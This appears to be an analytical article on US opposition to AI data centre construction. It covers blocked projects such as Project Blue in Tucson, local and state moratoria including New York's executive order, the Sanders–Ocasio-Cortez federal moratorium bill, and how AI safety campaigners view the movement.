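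Data Center Watch's public summary doesn't define "blocked" or "delayed", and the company sells the project-by-project data. Readers of the summary therefore can't tell how many of the 75 projects were stopped for good and how many were set back a few months. A $2 billion project waiting for a second hearing may add as much to the total as one a council has permanently rejected.

It is also hard to know how much of the delay opponents caused. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30 to 50 per cent of the 140 data centres due to open that year (42 to 70 of them) would open late or not at all. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists limited power supplies, shortages of grid equipment and local opposition among the reasons. At Seabrook, too, protesters were one of many causes of delay.

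Relae's figures for the third quarter are more useful because they leave out projects that were only delayed and show who made each decision. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments formally refused seven projects and ruled out four more with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. So in 11 of the 16 cases, officials made the decision and the company conceded nothing. The five withdrawals may count as concessions, though a developer that expects to lose a vote gives up little by withdrawing first.

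The opposition is large. Data Center Watch counted 396 active groups at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later, in every state except Hawaii. By its next report the number had risen only to 843, so the rapid growth may have ended. One petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures, though many of the signatories presumably live nowhere near the project. By comparison, the marches against AI companies in San Francisco attracted a few hundred people.

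### Project Blue, and what its developer did next

Project Blue, near Tucson, Arizona, shows how residents can stop a data centre and how the developer can get round their opposition. Beale Infrastructure wanted to build the campus on 290 acres of desert owned by Pima County.

1. In June 2025 the county's supervisors voted three to two to sell the company the land and rezone it.
2. Beale also asked the city of Tucson to annex the site, which would have let it use the city's water.
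3. Residents filled public meetings. They objected to the amount of water and electricity the campus would use, and to the secrecy around it. County officials had agreed not to name the intended user, which an earlier county memo identified as Amazon's cloud computing business.
4. On 6 August 2025 the city council voted unanimously against annexation.
5. Beale kept the site and switched to a design that would cool the computers with air and no longer needed the city's water for cooling.
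6. In December Arizona's utility commission approved an agreement to supply the electricity.

Tucson's council could refuse to supply water, but it did not control the land or the power supply. Seabrook's voters had also refused to supply water to their reactor, but that didn't stop the plant. Tucson's residents achieved more, because the new air-cooled design met their main objection. But air cooling generally uses more electricity, so the change probably worsened another problem they had objected to.

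In October 2025 Microsoft dropped a plan for a data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another site in the area. It was already building in the neighbouring village of Mount Pleasant, which approved 15 more Microsoft data centres in January 2026.

A company can move to another site cheaply only before it starts building. If each of ten possible sites independently has an even chance of rejecting it, the chance that all ten will do so is about one in a thousand. The true chance is higher, because opposition in one place encourages opposition in the next, but a company that needs only one site can still build after many refusals. Once it has built the data centre and connected the power, it is almost as tied to the site as Public Service was to Seabrook. Opponents therefore have the most influence over a particular site before construction,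 when the company can most easily go elsewhere.

### Local and state moratoriums

Some local governments have adopted moratoria before a developer chooses a site in their area. A moratorium suspends data centre approvals for a fixed period, usually so that officials can write rules on matters such as noise, water and distance from houses. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists several that local governments adopted in the summer of 2026.

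| Place | Length | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Superior, Wisconsin | One year | Google had proposed a $2 billion data centre in a neighbouring town across the Minnesota border |
| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | 18 months | The county wanted time to write land-use and environmental rules |
| Harpersville, Alabama | Six months | Developers had approached neighbouring communities |
| Independence County, Arkansas | Until the end of 2031 | Local water was limited, and no developer had proposed a project |

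Superior and Harpersville acted because of projects nearby, so officials there evidently expected developers to move from place to place. A statewide moratorium makes that harder. Legislators proposed one in 14 states in early 2026, and Data Center Watch says Maine came within one House vote of adopting the first. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill. *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (Hughes, 2026) reports that no state had a ban in effect on 1 July.

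New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on 4 June. Governor Kathy Hochul neither signed nor vetoed it at first. On 14 July she issued an executive order, which her office said would answer residents' concerns more quickly.

Her order stops the state's environmental department from issuing discretionary permits to new data centres over 50 megawatts for up to a year, while officials study data centres' effects on energy, water and air. It exempts hospitals, universities and research centres, as well as applications the department had already accepted as complete. WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, which carries the governor's announcement, says that projects may go ahead once the new standards are ready. Hochul also asked regulators to consider an insurance pool, paid for by developers, to protect customers if a planned data centre never uses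 the power requested for it.

The legislature's bill goes further. It would generally cover data centres of 20 megawatts or more, put them in a separate class of electricity customer and require some to supply their own power, according to *Gonzalez urges Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026). Developers would also have to get at least a third of their energy from renewable sources, which is one reason the state's Business Council opposes the bill. Hochul has until the end of 2026 to decide. Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, reported that supporters rallied on 2 December to press her to sign.

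Developers have begun to sue over local refusals, and TechRadar reports that some have won. Federal regulators eventually ended the local veto over reactor evacuation plans, and Congress could try something similar with data centres, though the politics are currently against it.

### The federal bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill on 25 March 2026 that would impose a nationwide moratorium on new data centres and the expansion of existing ones. The moratorium would last until Congress passes a law dealing with AI's economic, environmental and safety effects. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

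The bill has not come close to passing. The Associated Press thought it unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, PBS). In July a moratorium was "not on the table" in the House committee responsible for energy (Siegel and Portuondo, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, 2026). The House did pass, by a wide margin, a much milder measure that would make state regulators consider requiring data centres to pay for their own electricity (*Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck*, News From The States, 2026).

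The moratorium's prospects improved somewhat after the Democrats won both chambers in November. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) describes a press conference two weeks later at which current and newly elected members called for the bill. One of them was Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the committee that controls which bills reach the House floor. But the bill expires with the current Congress in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. President Trump would almost certainly veto it. *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) quotes him as saying that communities opposing data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor".

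### Why blocked projects have not slowed AI much

Opponents mostly complain about electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of land, and a company can do something about each of these. It can bring its own generators, recycle its cooling water or pay for a new school. If it satisfies the neighbours, it builds the data centre and trains the same models there, so even an agreement that solves the local problem can leave the danger that AI safety campaigners worry about unchanged.

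Total computing capacity has kept growing despite the opposition, and Uko reports that investment was still rising in September 2026. By that autumn, Anthropic alone had committed roughly $800 billion to computing, about six times the value of all the projects in Data Center Watch's record quarter. The two figures cover different periods, but they suggest how much construction opponents would have to stop. Even a ban on all new data centres would leave the existing ones running, and their owners could keep replacing old chips with faster ones.

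Local opposition may still slow the growth. Developers prefer sites with cheap power and willing neighbours, and each refusal pushes them towards a worse site. Data Center Watch says that in the second quarter, opponents disrupted more than half of the large projects it began tracking in that period. This probably overstates the effect, since a group that studies opposition is likely to notice the projects that attract it. Nobody has measured how much more computing there would be without the protests.

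### How AI safety campaigners see the opposition

Stop the AI Race has treated opponents of data centres as allies and welcomed them to its July 2026 march, though its formal demand did not mention data centres. PauseAI would rather restrict the supply of advanced chips, which would affect every new data centre regardless of location.

An alliance with local groups could help a small movement. Hundreds of these groups already know how to fill a council meeting, and their members vote in places where AI safety campaigners have hardly any supporters. Delaying construction might also give governments more time to write rules. But the allies want different things, and a county that gets a generous deal on water and taxes has no reason to keep fighting. Blocking construction in the United States may also lead companies to build in countries with weaker safety rules.

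The federal bill is meant to keep both groups together by making safety legislation a condition for resuming construction. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, presented it as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity". The office also cited Demis Hassabis's and Dario Amodei's conditional support for pausing or slowing down. Their remarks did not commit either company, and Sanders was using them to argue for a law that would apply to everyone.

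By November, supporters of the bill were also using the arguments of local opponents of data centres. At the press conference outside the Capitol, McGovern accused the White House of being "asleep at the switch when it comes to AI", while Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine talked about energy prices, strain on the grid, and dirty air and water. Pingree's argument probably wins more votes, but Congress could satisfy many of those voters by making data centres pay for their own power, as the House has already begun to do, without passing any law on AI safety.
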